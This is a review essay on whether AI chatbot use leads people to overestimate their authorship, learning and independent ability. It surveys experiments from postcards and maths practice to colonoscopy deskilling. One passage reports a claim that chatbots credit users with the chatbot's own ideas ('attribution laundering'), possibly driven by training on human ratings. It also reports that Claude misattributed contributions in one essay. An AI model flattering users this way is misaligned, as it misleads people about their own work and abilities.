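A feeling of ownership is hard to call right or wrong, because people mean different things by it. One student in *Is This Code Mine?* argued that "authorship belongs to whoever had the idea", while another would feel that the code was theirs only if they had written all of it. In *Choosing Between an LLM versus Search for Learning* (2024), students knew that they had written their essays with ChatGPT, but justified a sense of ownership by saying that they had checked the information, written the prompts or put the final text together. One felt more ownership because ChatGPT's answers came with no author to credit.

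People may also sign a text that they don't regard as theirs. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) studied this in July 2022, before ChatGPT was released. They had 30 people each produce four postcards from an imaginary visit to New York. Participants wrote one card themselves, edited up to 30 words of a GPT-3 text for another, and chose from three GPT-3 texts for another. For the remaining card, they received a finished text that they could not change. They then uploaded each card to a website with a blank field for the author's name.

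On a scale from "me" to "AI", 30 people mostly said that three AI-generated cards should belong to the AI. Yet for each card, only six or seven of them mentioned AI as an author, and most of the others entered just their own name. People felt a stronger sense of ownership when they had more control over the text.

These people clearly took credit without being confused about who wrote the text. Seventeen of the 30 participants said that labeling texts written with AI's help shouldn't be compulsory. Some called the AI a tool, and one worried that friends would be offended by a message the sender "couldn't be bothered" to write. Postcards are also low-stakes, and people expect to sign them. In a second study with 96 people, Draxler and colleagues compared the AI with a supposedly human ghostwriter, and the gap between felt ownership and declared authorship was larger for the human. So the habit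 of not crediting a ghostwriter isn't specific to AI.

How researchers ask probably also affects whether people credit the AI. Most of the programming students in New South Wales were willing to credit ChatGPT in some form, but Bergh and Vassar gave them a list of answers that included acknowledging it. The postcard writers had to think of mentioning the AI themselves.

### Do users overestimate their share of the thinking?

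*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* cites a figure of 11–26% as a sign that users overestimate their own contributions. The figure comes from *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026), in which Kim, Mindel and colleagues analysed 638 real conversations with chatbots about programming, data analysis, writing and planning.

Their method uses AI models to split each conversation into goals, such as a day's itinerary in Manhattan, and into small requirements, such as a rest stop after lunch. It then traces each requirement to the messages that led to it, including those that only prompted the other party to think of it. By this measure, the chatbots did 11–26% of the goal-shaping, depending on the task, and almost all of the work of carrying out the goals.

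Kim and colleagues had no record of how much these users thought they had contributed. If anything, the 11–26% means users really did most of the goal-shaping.

The researchers examined beliefs in a separate study with only ten people, who planned a trip with a chatbot. Participants rated their own and the chatbot's contributions from 1 to 5, looked at an analysis of their conversation, and rated the contributions again. The table shows the average changes.

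| | Own contribution | Chatbot's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | −1.8 | +0.5 |
| Goal-shaping | +0.2 | −0.4 |

After seeing the analysis, people thought they had done much less of the execution than they had first believed. For goal-shaping, which the 11–26% refers to, the averages moved slightly the other way. The results from these ten people therefore give some support to the claim in *Metacognitive Scaffolds* for execution, but none for goal-shaping. Individual ratings changed more than the averages did. Ratings of the chatbot's goal-shaping moved up or down by an average of 1.6 points, so some people had apparently overrated it and others had underrated it. Kim and colleagues point out that some people may just have adjusted their answers to match the numbers on the screen.

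People may still overlook the chatbot's influence on details. In the real conversations, chatbots introduced 33% of the individual requirements in academic writing and 47% in data analysis, but contributed much less to the overall direction. Nine of the ten participants said the analysis helped them notice something new about the collaboration. One participant agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

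The way chatbots phrase their answers might add to the confusion. In *Dead Cognitions*, an essay written with the AI model Claude, Tuor (2026) argues that chatbots often introduce their own conclusions with phrases like "building on your insight", which leads users to believe the insight was theirs. Tuor calls this "attribution laundering" and suggests that training on human ratings encourages it, because people prefer answers that flatter them.

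The essay has no data on what users believe, but the way it was written provides a small example. Tuor asked Claude to colour the text according to who had contributed what, and had to correct the result. Claude had credited Tuor with noticing a gap in the literature that Claude had identified, but had not credited Tuor with the idea of using colours. An experimenter could test the hypothesis by randomly varying whether a chatbot praises users for ideas that the chatbot came up with, then asking the users a week later whose ideas they were.

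### Does AI help make people think they are more able?

People who mistake a chatbot's idea for their own have a reason to think they are more creative, but none of the studies of memory and authorship checked whether they do. Other experiments provide little direct evidence, and most of it doesn't show that people rate their own abilities more highly after using AI. In the first of the logic-problem experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, people's average estimate of what they could do alone was almost the same before and after they used the chatbot.

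*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) compared how students in a treatment group, most of whom used AI in the first session, and students in a control group predicted their own test scores. The predictions were nearly the same, at 37.2% in the treatment group and 37.8% in the control group, and both were well below the actual average of 51.2%.

Students in the control group expected AI to raise their scores by 25.5 percentage points, while those in the treatment group put the gain at 3.0 points. The actual effect was 3.9 points. Working with AI did not make these students overrate themselves, and those who had used it were much more realistic about its benefits.

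In the event-planning experiments by Colombatto and colleagues, the boost from AI advice had only a limited effect on people's confidence beyond the event they had just planned. People also became more confident in the AI, which the researchers take as a sign that people gave it some of the credit. They also suggest that the events, which ranged from a camping trip to recruitment, may have been too different for success with one to change people's expectations about the next.

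Some studies do find that AI raises people's belief in their abilities. Bergh and Vassar cite one in which programming students with access to ChatGPT reported higher self-efficacy, or belief in their ability to succeed, than a control group. The students with ChatGPT also scored higher on computational thinking, so their added confidence may have been justified. Bergh and Vassar also cite a study that found increases in both self-efficacy and achievement among students who collaborated with an AI agent.

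A more decisive experiment would repeat Ward's third Google experiment with a chatbot and compare the scores people predict for a second, unaided test with the scores they get. Asking them whether they or the chatbot came up with each answer would also show whether the people who forget the chatbot's part are the ones who overestimate their scores.

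## Do students who study with AI think they have learned more than they have?

In some experiments they do, mostly because students who learned less with AI did not notice. In others, students who used AI expected lower scores than students who didn't use it, or said they had learned less.

A lower test score doesn't by itself show overconfidence, because a student may have expected to do badly. Most researchers ask students to rate themselves on a scale, such as 1 to 5, which can't be compared directly with a test score. Researchers can only check whether AI users rate themselves higher than a comparison group without scoring higher, or rate themselves the same while scoring lower. Either pattern means AI users overestimate themselves relative to that group, but doesn't show how accurate either group is.

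### Practising maths with GPT-4

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, describe a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise maths in one of three ways:

- The control group had only their textbook and notes.
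- The GPT Base group also had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, running GPT-4.
- The GPT Tutor group had a chatbot that gave hints instead of answers. Teachers had helped to write its instructions, which included the correct solutions.

*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment with four 90-minute sessions. The teacher went over a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems without laptops, books or notes. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades. The table compares the two AI groups with the control group. The last two rows come from surveys that accompanied the experiment.

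| Compared with the control group | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Exam score without AI | 17% lower | About the same |
| How much they thought they had learned | About as much | – |
| How well they thought they had done on the exam | – | Better |

Both AI groups overestimated themselves relative to the control group. But as with Ward's third Google experiment, these comparisons can't rule out that the AI users were about right and the control group underestimated itself.

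The two mistakes also differ in kind, because the GPT Base students failed to notice a loss, whereas the GPT Tutor students believed in an advantage that didn't exist. Students can miss a loss without feeling cleverer than before. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier draft of the paper, reports that students often copied solutions from GPT Base but did not perceive any harm to their learning or later performance. To notice that GPT Base had reduced her learning, a student would have needed to know how much she would have learned by practising without it. She couldn't find out by comparing herself with a classmate, because the whole class had practised in the same way.

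Their practice results may have misled them, since they had solved more than twice as many problems as the control group. But the GPT Base students had also done better on the practice problems, and they did not think they had learned more. Perhaps they discounted those results because they knew they had copied many of the answers.

GPT Base solved the problems correctly only about half the time. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news site, its step-by-step approach was wrong 42% of the time and its arithmetic 8% of the time. Students may have learned some incorrect methods, which could explain part of their lower exam scores. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, which would remove one cause of poor learning but also make practice scores even less informative about what a student can do alone.

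Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work, reports that even high-achieving students who used AI were too optimistic about their learning.

### A chatbot or a notepad

In a classroom experiment by Cambridge University Press and Assessment and Microsoft Research, pupils each rated two ways of studying, so the two ratings can be compared for each pupil. Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues recruited 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 from seven English schools and analysed data from 344 of them (*Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*).

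Each pupil studied two short history texts, one on apartheid in South Africa and one on the Cuban Missile Crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each. Everyone used a GPT-3.5 chatbot for one text. For the other, the researchers randomly assigned 184 pupils to take notes and 160 to use both the chatbot and notes. The pupils rated each activity right after finishing it. Three days later, they took an unannounced test with 22 questions about each text, without any help.

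The delayed test without AI is a strength of the study. According to a review that Kreijkes and colleagues cite, some apparent learning gains may reflect the quality of the chatbot's work, because several experiments let students use the chatbot during the assessment.

The table shows the average result with the chatbot alone minus the result with the other activity.

| | Chatbot minus notes | Chatbot minus chatbot with notes |
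|---|---|---|
| **Ratings right after studying (1 to 5)** | | |
| Helpfulness for understanding and learning | +0.41 | −0.03 |
| Own performance | 0.00 | −0.11 |
| Difficulty | −0.51 | −0.41 |
| **Scores three days later** | | |
| Facts from the text (out of 20) | −1.97 | −0.73 |
| Comprehension (out of 12) | −0.89 | −0.31 |
| Free recall (out of 50) | −1.04 | +0.12 |

Pupils remembered and understood more of the text when they took notes than when they used the chatbot, but they thought they had performed equally well with both. Imprecision in the ratings doesn't fully explain this, because the confidence interval for the difference in ratings runs from −0.14 to +0.14 points, or about 0.15 standard deviations in either direction, while scores on factual questions differed by 0.44 standard deviations. Each pupil rated both activities, so the result can't come from one group using the scale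 more generously than the other.

The pupils also rated the chatbot as more helpful than notes, and they may have had good reason. In Schools Week's *Note taking is still king but can AI help kids understand context*, the researchers point out that the test covered only what was in the text. Pupils often asked about other things, such as Nelson Mandela's life story, and their most common request was for more information or a deeper explanation. A pupil who learned why Americans feared communism may have been right to find the chatbot helpful, even though she got no marks for that knowledge.

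The pupils may also have understood the text as well as they thought on the day, and then forgotten more of it over the next three days. A short test straight after the rating would have shown whether they misjudged their understanding or failed to foresee how much they would forget. The phrase "own performance" is also ambiguous, because a pupil could take it to mean how well she had carried out the activity.

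In the paper, 42% of students preferred the chatbot to note-taking, 27% preferred notes, and the rest had no preference or weren't sure, although the paper's summary says that most preferred the chatbot. Students' reasons for choosing the chatbot included that it was easy and quick to use, and neither reason implies a false belief about learning.

Pupils scored slightly better on facts and comprehension when they combined the chatbot with notes than when they used the chatbot alone, but again they did not rate the combination as more helpful. About a quarter of them had copied heavily from the chatbot into their notes. No group only read the text, so the experiment shows that the chatbot was worse than taking notes, but not that it was worse than reading alone.

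### Feeling that one has made progress

A final test score alone can't show whether students are wrong about how much they learned, because learning is a change from what they knew before. *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) reports two laboratory experiments in which people took tests before and after studying the programming language Python. Most of the 107 participants in the first experiment and the 69 in the second had never used it. They had 45 minutes to work through explanations and 24 practice exercises, and a random half could ask a chatbot running GPT-3.5 for help. Each test had 20 questions, and nobody could use AI while taking it.

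| Average questions solved | First experiment: no AI | First experiment: AI | Second experiment: no AI | Second experiment: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before | 3.1 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Practice | 15.1 | 16.3 | 14.3 | 18.0 |
| Test after | 7.9 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 8.8 |
| Improvement | 4.8 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 5.0 |

*AI Meets the Classroom* reports two experiments. In the second, where participants could copy and paste, the chatbot helped them solve more practice exercises, but neither experiment found a clear difference in improvement between the groups. After the final test, participants rated their learning progress on a five-point scale. According to a reader's published notes on the paper, access to AI raised perceived learning by more than actual learning.

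These people had just tried to program without AI, and the software had notified them each time they solved a question, so they had better evidence about their ability than most students have when rating a study session. If they still overrated their progress, the usual advice to try a problem alone wouldn't be enough to correct them.

However, there are two less worrying explanations. First, people may have rated how much they knew at the end rather than how much they had learned. In the second experiment, AI users finished two questions ahead of the others, but they had started about one question ahead. Second, AI may have helped a little. A rough 95% confidence interval for the second experiment runs from 0.9 fewer questions of improvement with AI to 2.5 more, so participants who felt a small benefit could have been right.

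The same distinction between level and change applies to a 2026 study from Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea. *You Did Not Learn That With AI*, a newsletter essay (Illingworth, 2026), describes how researchers had 88 students work through high-school-level questions in three stages: understanding a concept, solving the problem and reviewing the answer. The students were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o at one of these stages. Those who used it while solving problems scored higher on a later test than those who used it only to understand the concept.

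Within the problem-solving group, the heaviest chatbot users scored lower on the test but reported more learning and greater satisfaction. The researchers assigned students to a stage but did not decide how much they used the chatbot, so this is a correlation. If the three groups were the same size, this one had about 29 students. In a group that small, a correlation must reach about 0.37 to be statistically distinguishable from zero.

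Students who find a subject difficult have more reason to ask a chatbot for help, and would probably score lower with or without one. They may also have more to learn. A student who goes from two right answers to five has learned more than one who stays at eight, even though her final score is lower, so both could have rated their learning accurately. Illingworth concludes that the tool causes false confidence, but the correlation doesn't show either that the confidence is false or that the tool causes it.

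### The same explanation, from a chatbot or on a page

In November 2026, newspapers reported that students who learned from a chatbot were more confident than students who read texts, but did worse. The primary paper, *Overconfidence without Understanding*, uses an experiment with 102 university students in Chile to test whether chatbots strengthen the illusion of explanatory depth.

Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, a conference presentation of the same experiment, set out the procedure:

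1. Students received four questions, such as how zippers work. One group asked a customised version of ChatGPT, which returned an explanation that the researchers had prepared with AI. A second group read the same explanations on a screen without knowing where they came from. A third group received nothing.
2. The students rated from 1 to 7 how good an explanation they could give.
3. They wrote their explanations.
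4. They rated what they had written on the same scale.

Ratings fell after writing, and they fell most in the chatbot group. That group's ratings dropped 0.54 points more than those of students who read the same texts (95% confidence interval roughly 0.05 to 1.03) and 0.90 points more than those of students who had received nothing.

According to *Estudiar usando ChatGPT genera una falsa sensación de conocimiento*, a report in the Argentine newspaper El Día, two specialists gave the chatbot group's explanations an average score of 2.47 out of 4 and the text group's 2.75. The chatbot group also wrote less, averaging 43.8 words compared with 59.6.

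El Día describes the chatbot users as more confident in their knowledge, but a larger drop from their predictions to their later self-ratings does not prove that. The chatbot users may have predicted better explanations than the readers did. Or both groups may have made similar predictions, and the chatbot users then rated themselves lower because their explanations were weaker. In that case, using the chatbot reduced what they learned without raising their confidence, much as GPT Base did.

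In the internet experiments by Mattes and Pieschl, participants seemed to use more lenient standards than the raters. This study avoids that problem because students judged their own explanations both times, by their own standards. They might have become stricter while writing, but that should have happened in the text group too.

Since both groups saw the same explanations, the content can't account for the difference between them. Asking a question and getting a reply may make people feel they helped work out the answer. Students may also have trusted the explanation more because it came from ChatGPT, or read it less carefully. The readers didn't know that an AI had written their texts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of knowing the source. Telling half of the readers that ChatGPT wrote the text would help separate the two.

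### AI users who expected to do worse

Ballotti's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *AI Assistance and Metacognitive Calibration*, comes close to the experiment needed to test whether using a chatbot inflates people's expectations of how well they will do without it. Participants watched a statistics lecture and then solved practice problems. Ballotti randomly assigned them to have AI throughout, only after a delay, or not at all. They then estimated how well they would do on a test without outside help, and took the test.

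Ballotti reports finding none of the overconfidence that earlier research had described. People who always had AI predicted significantly lower scores than people who worked without it, while those who got it after a delay did not. Ballotti had expected AI users to be overconfident because people in Fisher and Oppenheimer's experiments took credit for outside help.

The AI users' lower predictions could still have been too high if their scores fell even further, and the dissertation's summary is unclear about whether scores fell. It mentions small positive effects of practice with AI on learning, but concludes that AI harmed test performance. If scores did fall, the AI users may have been right to expect less. The predictions do show that people didn't treat the chatbot's help as proof of their own ability. Watching an AI solve statistics problems might have made them more aware of how little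 they could do themselves.

This agrees with the first logic experiment by Fernandes and colleagues and with *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, in which students underestimated their scores with or without AI.

### When chatbot users say they learned less

The largest set of experiments found that people who used a chatbot felt they had learned less than people who used web search. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 people. Participants used either a chatbot or web search to research a topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, then wrote advice on it for a friend. After writing the advice, they rated how much they had learned, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow*.

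Melumad (2025) reports in an article on the research, *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, that chatbot users felt they had learned less. They also put less effort into the advice they wrote, which was shorter, less factual and more generic. Readers who did not know which tool the writers had used found the advice less informative and were less likely to follow it.

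Chatbot users might have learned less simply because they came across fewer facts. The researchers therefore gave both groups identical facts in one experiment, and in another compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI Overview, a summary that appears on the results page. The pattern remained in both experiments, and in a third that used a version of ChatGPT with links to its sources. Only about one in four of the roughly 800 participants in that third experiment clicked on a link.

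The chatbot users thought they had learned less than the searchers, and their advice was also worse, so their self-assessment was accurate at least in direction. This counts against the idea that a polished chatbot answer always makes people overestimate what they know.

The chatbot users rated their learning lower than the web searchers did, but their ratings weren't necessarily accurate. The main measure of learning was a piece of advice, not a test with right and wrong answers, so we can't tell whether their ratings were too high or too low. The web searchers may also have been overconfident, since experiments by Fisher and colleagues suggest that searching the web raises people's ratings of their own knowledge. If so, the chatbot users could have rated themselves lower and still been somewhat overconfident.

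### Study guides that ask questions

Students also use AI to prepare study materials. In a master's thesis at the University of Maryland, *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension*, Klopukh (2026) compared three ways of reviewing a text. Participants read passages about the natural and social sciences and judged how well they had understood them. They then reread the passages, read a study guide written by ChatGPT, or filled in the blanks in a ChatGPT guide, before taking a multiple-choice test.

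Neither guide improved overall test scores compared with rereading, although participants found both more enjoyable and engaging. The guide with blanks helped with questions that matched the blanks. It also reduced overconfidence. Compared with participants who reread the texts or used the plain guide, those who used the guide with blanks made judgments of their understanding that better matched their scores, and they could better tell which texts they understood well and which they did not.

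ChatGPT wrote both guides, so the improvement can't be due to AI authorship alone. The obvious difference is that a student who can't fill in a blank discovers a gap in her knowledge. That fits the theory that outside help causes overconfidence when it keeps people from discovering such gaps. But the participants didn't ask ChatGPT their own questions, so the result is weak evidence about open-ended conversations with a chatbot.

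Klopukh also describes a meta-analysis by Wang and Fan of 51 studies of ChatGPT in education. On average, ChatGPT had strong positive effects on students' performance and their perceptions of learning. These averages don't show whether students are overconfident, because perceptions may have risen more than performance, less, or by the same amount. Some of the studies had as few as nine people in a group. Findings also differ on whether confidence rises at all. Klopukh cites one study in which ChatGPT users were less confident in their programming ability and another in which they were more confident in their ability to solve problems.

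### Could wording or timing explain the disagreement?

The table groups the main results by what learners judged. The direction of error is relative to the comparison group unless it says otherwise.

| Judgment | Study and comparison | When learners made it | AI users' judgment | AI users' result | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount learned | Bastani and colleagues: GPT Base, no AI | Surveys during the study | Similar | Lower | Too high |
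| Amount learned | Melumad and Yun: chatbot, web search | After writing advice | Lower | Weaker advice | None apparent |
| Amount learned | Sungkyunkwan study, from Illingworth: heavier users, lighter users | After studying | Higher | Lower | Unclear, because it is a correlation |
| Progress | Lehmann and colleagues: chatbot, no AI | After the test | Higher | No clear difference | Possibly too high |
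| Helpfulness of the activity | Kreijkes and colleagues: chatbot, notes | Right after studying | Higher | Lower | Too high for learning the text itself |
| Own performance in the activity | Kreijkes and colleagues: chatbot, notes | Right after studying | Similar | Lower | Too high |
| Exam performance | Bastani and colleagues: GPT Tutor, no AI | Surveys during the study | Higher | Similar | Too high |
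| Score on a test without help | Ballotti: constant AI, no AI | Before the test | Lower | Probably lower | No overconfidence found |
| Quality of one's explanation | Aslanov and Felmer: chatbot, same text | Before and after writing | Fell more after writing | Lower | Too high before writing, by their own later rating |
| Understanding of a text | Klopukh: guide with blanks, rereading | Before the test | Less overconfident | Similar overall | Smaller overestimate |

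The timing of the ratings can explain part of the disagreement. The Chilean students first rated themselves before trying to explain anything, while the participants in Melumad and Yun's experiments had already written their advice. Someone who has just struggled to write a paragraph about vegetable gardens has good reason to think she learned little. The Chilean chatbot users lowered their ratings after writing, and by more than the readers did. If Melumad and Yun had asked their question before the writing task, chatbot users might have felt they had learned as much as the searchers.

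But the timing of a judgment does not fully explain whether it is inflated. Ballotti's participants were not overconfident even though they made their predictions before the test, and the Python learners may have overrated their progress even though they rated it after the test.

Students' answers also depend on how the question is worded. The English pupils answered several questions at the same time about the same two activities, and they favoured the chatbot when rating its helpfulness but not when rating their own performance. A researcher who had asked only about helpfulness would have found a larger mismatch with the test scores. Students also find it hard to say how much they have learned, because they have to remember what they knew before. A question about a test without AI at least makes clear that the chatbot's contribution doesn't count. That may be why *Experimental Evidence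 on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Ballotti, and Fernandes and colleagues all found that using AI did not raise people's estimates of what they could do alone.

The GPT Tutor students are the main exception. They were judging an exam they had taken without AI, and they still overestimated how well they had done relative to the control group. Neither a vague question nor inexperience with the test explains this. They differed from Ballotti's participants in other ways, including age and subject, and their chatbot was designed to give hints and let them do much of the work. Students who reach an answer with the help of hints may find it easier to believe they could have solved the problem alone than students who watch a chatbot solve it.

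## Does the misjudgment last once the AI is gone, or grow with use?

In several studies, people did worse without AI after they had used it, over periods from 15 minutes to several months. The studies collected little data that could show whether people also became worse at judging themselves.

### What a test over time needs

The algebra student from earlier expected to solve eight of ten problems alone but solved five. The table shows four possible outcomes three months later.

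| Three months later | Expects to solve alone | Solves alone | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 8 | 5 | +3 |
| Her skill has faded and she hasn't noticed | 8 | 3 | +5 |
| Her skill has faded and she knows it | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| An exam has corrected her | 5 | 5 | 0 |

If her skill fades, her score drops by two whether or not she notices, but her misjudgment grows if she doesn't notice and disappears if she does. A researcher who only tests her can't tell which has happened. Her overestimation can also grow without her becoming more confident. So a study needs to measure both what people expect to achieve alone and what they do achieve, at least twice in the same people.

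It also needs a comparison group, because people forget algebra over three months without any help from AI, and may not notice that either. The part of the change that AI accounts for is

$$(\text{bias}_{\text{later}} - \text{bias}_{\text{earlier}})_{\text{AI}} - (\text{bias}_{\text{later}} - \text{bias}_{\text{earlier}})_{\text{no AI}}$$

If the average bias grows from 3 to 5 problems among people who use AI and from 3 to 4 among people who don't, AI accounts for half of the growth among its users.

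Researchers can find out whether the misjudgment lasts by letting people use AI for a while, taking it away and testing them after a delay. To find out whether it grows, they need people who keep using AI between tests. In both cases, they have to decide whether to tell people their scores, because someone who learns that she got five out of ten will probably predict her next score better.

### A quarter of an hour

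The shortest of these studies has the best comparison groups. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 1,222 people, each lasting about 15 minutes. Participants worked on fractions or reading comprehension questions, and about half, randomly chosen, had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had the solutions, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

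| Last three problems, without AI | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment (305 people analysed) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a weak solver with GPT-5 could easily solve that many. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues used a pretest without AI to decide whom to exclude, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping the second time could easily be due to chance.

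People who had used AI gave up more often, but even if they would have solved every extra problem they skipped, that would explain at most about half of the gap in each experiment. They also made more mistakes on the problems they tried. Some of this may be due to missed practice rather than lost ability, since the comparison group had just worked through the earlier problems by themselves.

In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. When they later worked alone, they solved 65% of the fraction problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints. This suggests that how people use AI matters, but participants chose how to use it. Those who said they hadn't used the assistant at all solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group that never had one. An unused assistant can't have improved their scores, so these groups probably differed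 in ability or motivation from the start, although they scored similarly on the three easy pretest problems.

These experiments measured how many problems people solved and how many they skipped, not how people judged their own ability. A person might skip a problem because she lacks confidence that she can solve it, or because it now seems like too much trouble. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who never work alone don't find out what they are capable of. They predict a broader "metacognitive decay" over time, but leave that prediction for future research to test. They tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the effect may have worn off within hours.

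### Four weeks of judging the news

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, followed the same people for a month. They recruited 105 participants and analysed the 67 who completed all the sessions and passed the attention checks. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants did the following:

1. They judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake.
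2. They discussed the same items with a GPT-4o chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, then judged the items again.
3. They judged four new items without the chatbot.

The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points during the conversations. On the new items that followed, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of this decline came from fake items, while accuracy on real ones stayed about the same.

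The judgments at the start of each session are a better measure of a lasting change, because participants had not talked to the chatbot for two weeks. The decline in those judgments was 6.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7, so participants may have lost no skill between sessions. Rani and colleagues think that the larger decline right after the conversations came at least partly from short-term dependence or mental fatigue, and that participants recovered before the next session.

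The MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* shows that the 15-point decline was between two tests, each taken straight after a chatbot session. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* instead describes it as a comparison with performance "before the study started", which makes it sound like people lost skill they had when they arrived.

The experiment had no group without AI, so we don't know how people would have done judging the same items three times without a chatbot. They might have become bored and careless anyway. Calling this a month of AI use also overstates the exposure, because the experiment involved only three sessions of about 40 minutes.

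Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 with every judgment, but Rani and colleagues don't report how confidence changed over the weeks. If people became less sure as they became less accurate, they noticed their decline, but if their confidence stayed the same, their overconfidence grew. The researchers have published their data, so others could check, though they would have to pool the ratings across people because each person had only four new items per session.

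At the beginning and end of the month, the study's participants wrote about whether the chatbot had taught them to tell true information from false. Rani and colleagues sorted them into five groups by how their answers changed. They called 18 of the 67 "Progressive Learners", who were sceptical at first but later said they had learned from the AI. MIT News reports that roughly a quarter of participants felt they were improving "even as their performance declined".

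The decline is an average for all 67 people, so it doesn't show that these 18 got worse. If they did, that would be a clear case of growing overestimation. Their answers are also hard to compare with a score. One participant had learned to check whether other credible sources carry the same story, which is good advice but of little use in a test where people judge an item on the spot. The groups also seem to overlap, since Rani and colleagues use the same participant's answers to illustrate both growing scepticism towards the AI and growing dependence on it.

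### Forty-five days after studying

Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, tested whether studying with ChatGPT makes a difference after the studying ends. He gave 120 business students at a Brazilian university two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in AI, randomly assigning them to use either ChatGPT or only conventional sources such as textbooks and web search. About 45 days later, they took a surprise 20-question multiple-choice test. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the other group 68.5%.

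Only 85 of the 120 students took the test. The two groups lost 17 and 18 students, but not necessarily the same kinds of students. For example, if weak students who had studied conventionally were especially likely to skip the test, the gap would look larger than it was.

The ChatGPT users had also studied less, averaging 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap fell from 11 points to 6.5. The full gap may be the better guide to what happens in practice, since saving time is one of the main reasons to use ChatGPT. The adjusted gap is a better indication of how effective an hour of study with ChatGPT is.

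Barcaui concludes that the ChatGPT users forgot faster, but nobody tested the students when they finished studying. The paper's forgetting curves simply start both groups at 100%. The ChatGPT users may have learned less and then forgotten at the same rate, as Bergh and Vassar's programming students seem to have done over 48 hours. The test also covered all the topics, although Barcaui assigned each student only one, so many of the questions may have been about things a student had heard in a classmate's presentation or not at all.

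Barcaui did not ask the students to estimate their scores, so the experiment does not show whether the ChatGPT users overestimated what they knew. It also does not show the effect of using AI continuously for 45 days, because the assigned use ended with the presentations. Most students in both groups already used ChatGPT or similar tools frequently, and they were presumably free to keep using them until the test.

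### Months of working with AI

The best-known evidence from working life comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then had it on for some days and off for others.

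In the three months before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate fell to 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Budzyń and colleagues used existing records and had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI. This matters because the centres' intake of patients changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the new patients may have differed in ways the records don't show.

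Another reason for caution is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the later examinations done with AI, compared with 28.4% before the AI arrived, although this difference could be chance. If the AI had only made doctors worse when they worked without it, detection with its help should not have fallen. A change in the patients could explain both declines, as could a system that made doctors less attentive in general and only partly made up for it.

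*Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on doctors' skill after exposure to AI in only one study, the Polish one. However, a Norwegian trial from June 2026 did not find a decline. In that trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of 5 mm or more.

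| | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did clearly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, who are the closest match to those in Poland, a rough calculation suggests that the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, but not much further. The trial is evidence against a lasting decline as large as the Polish one, but it can't rule out a smaller one.

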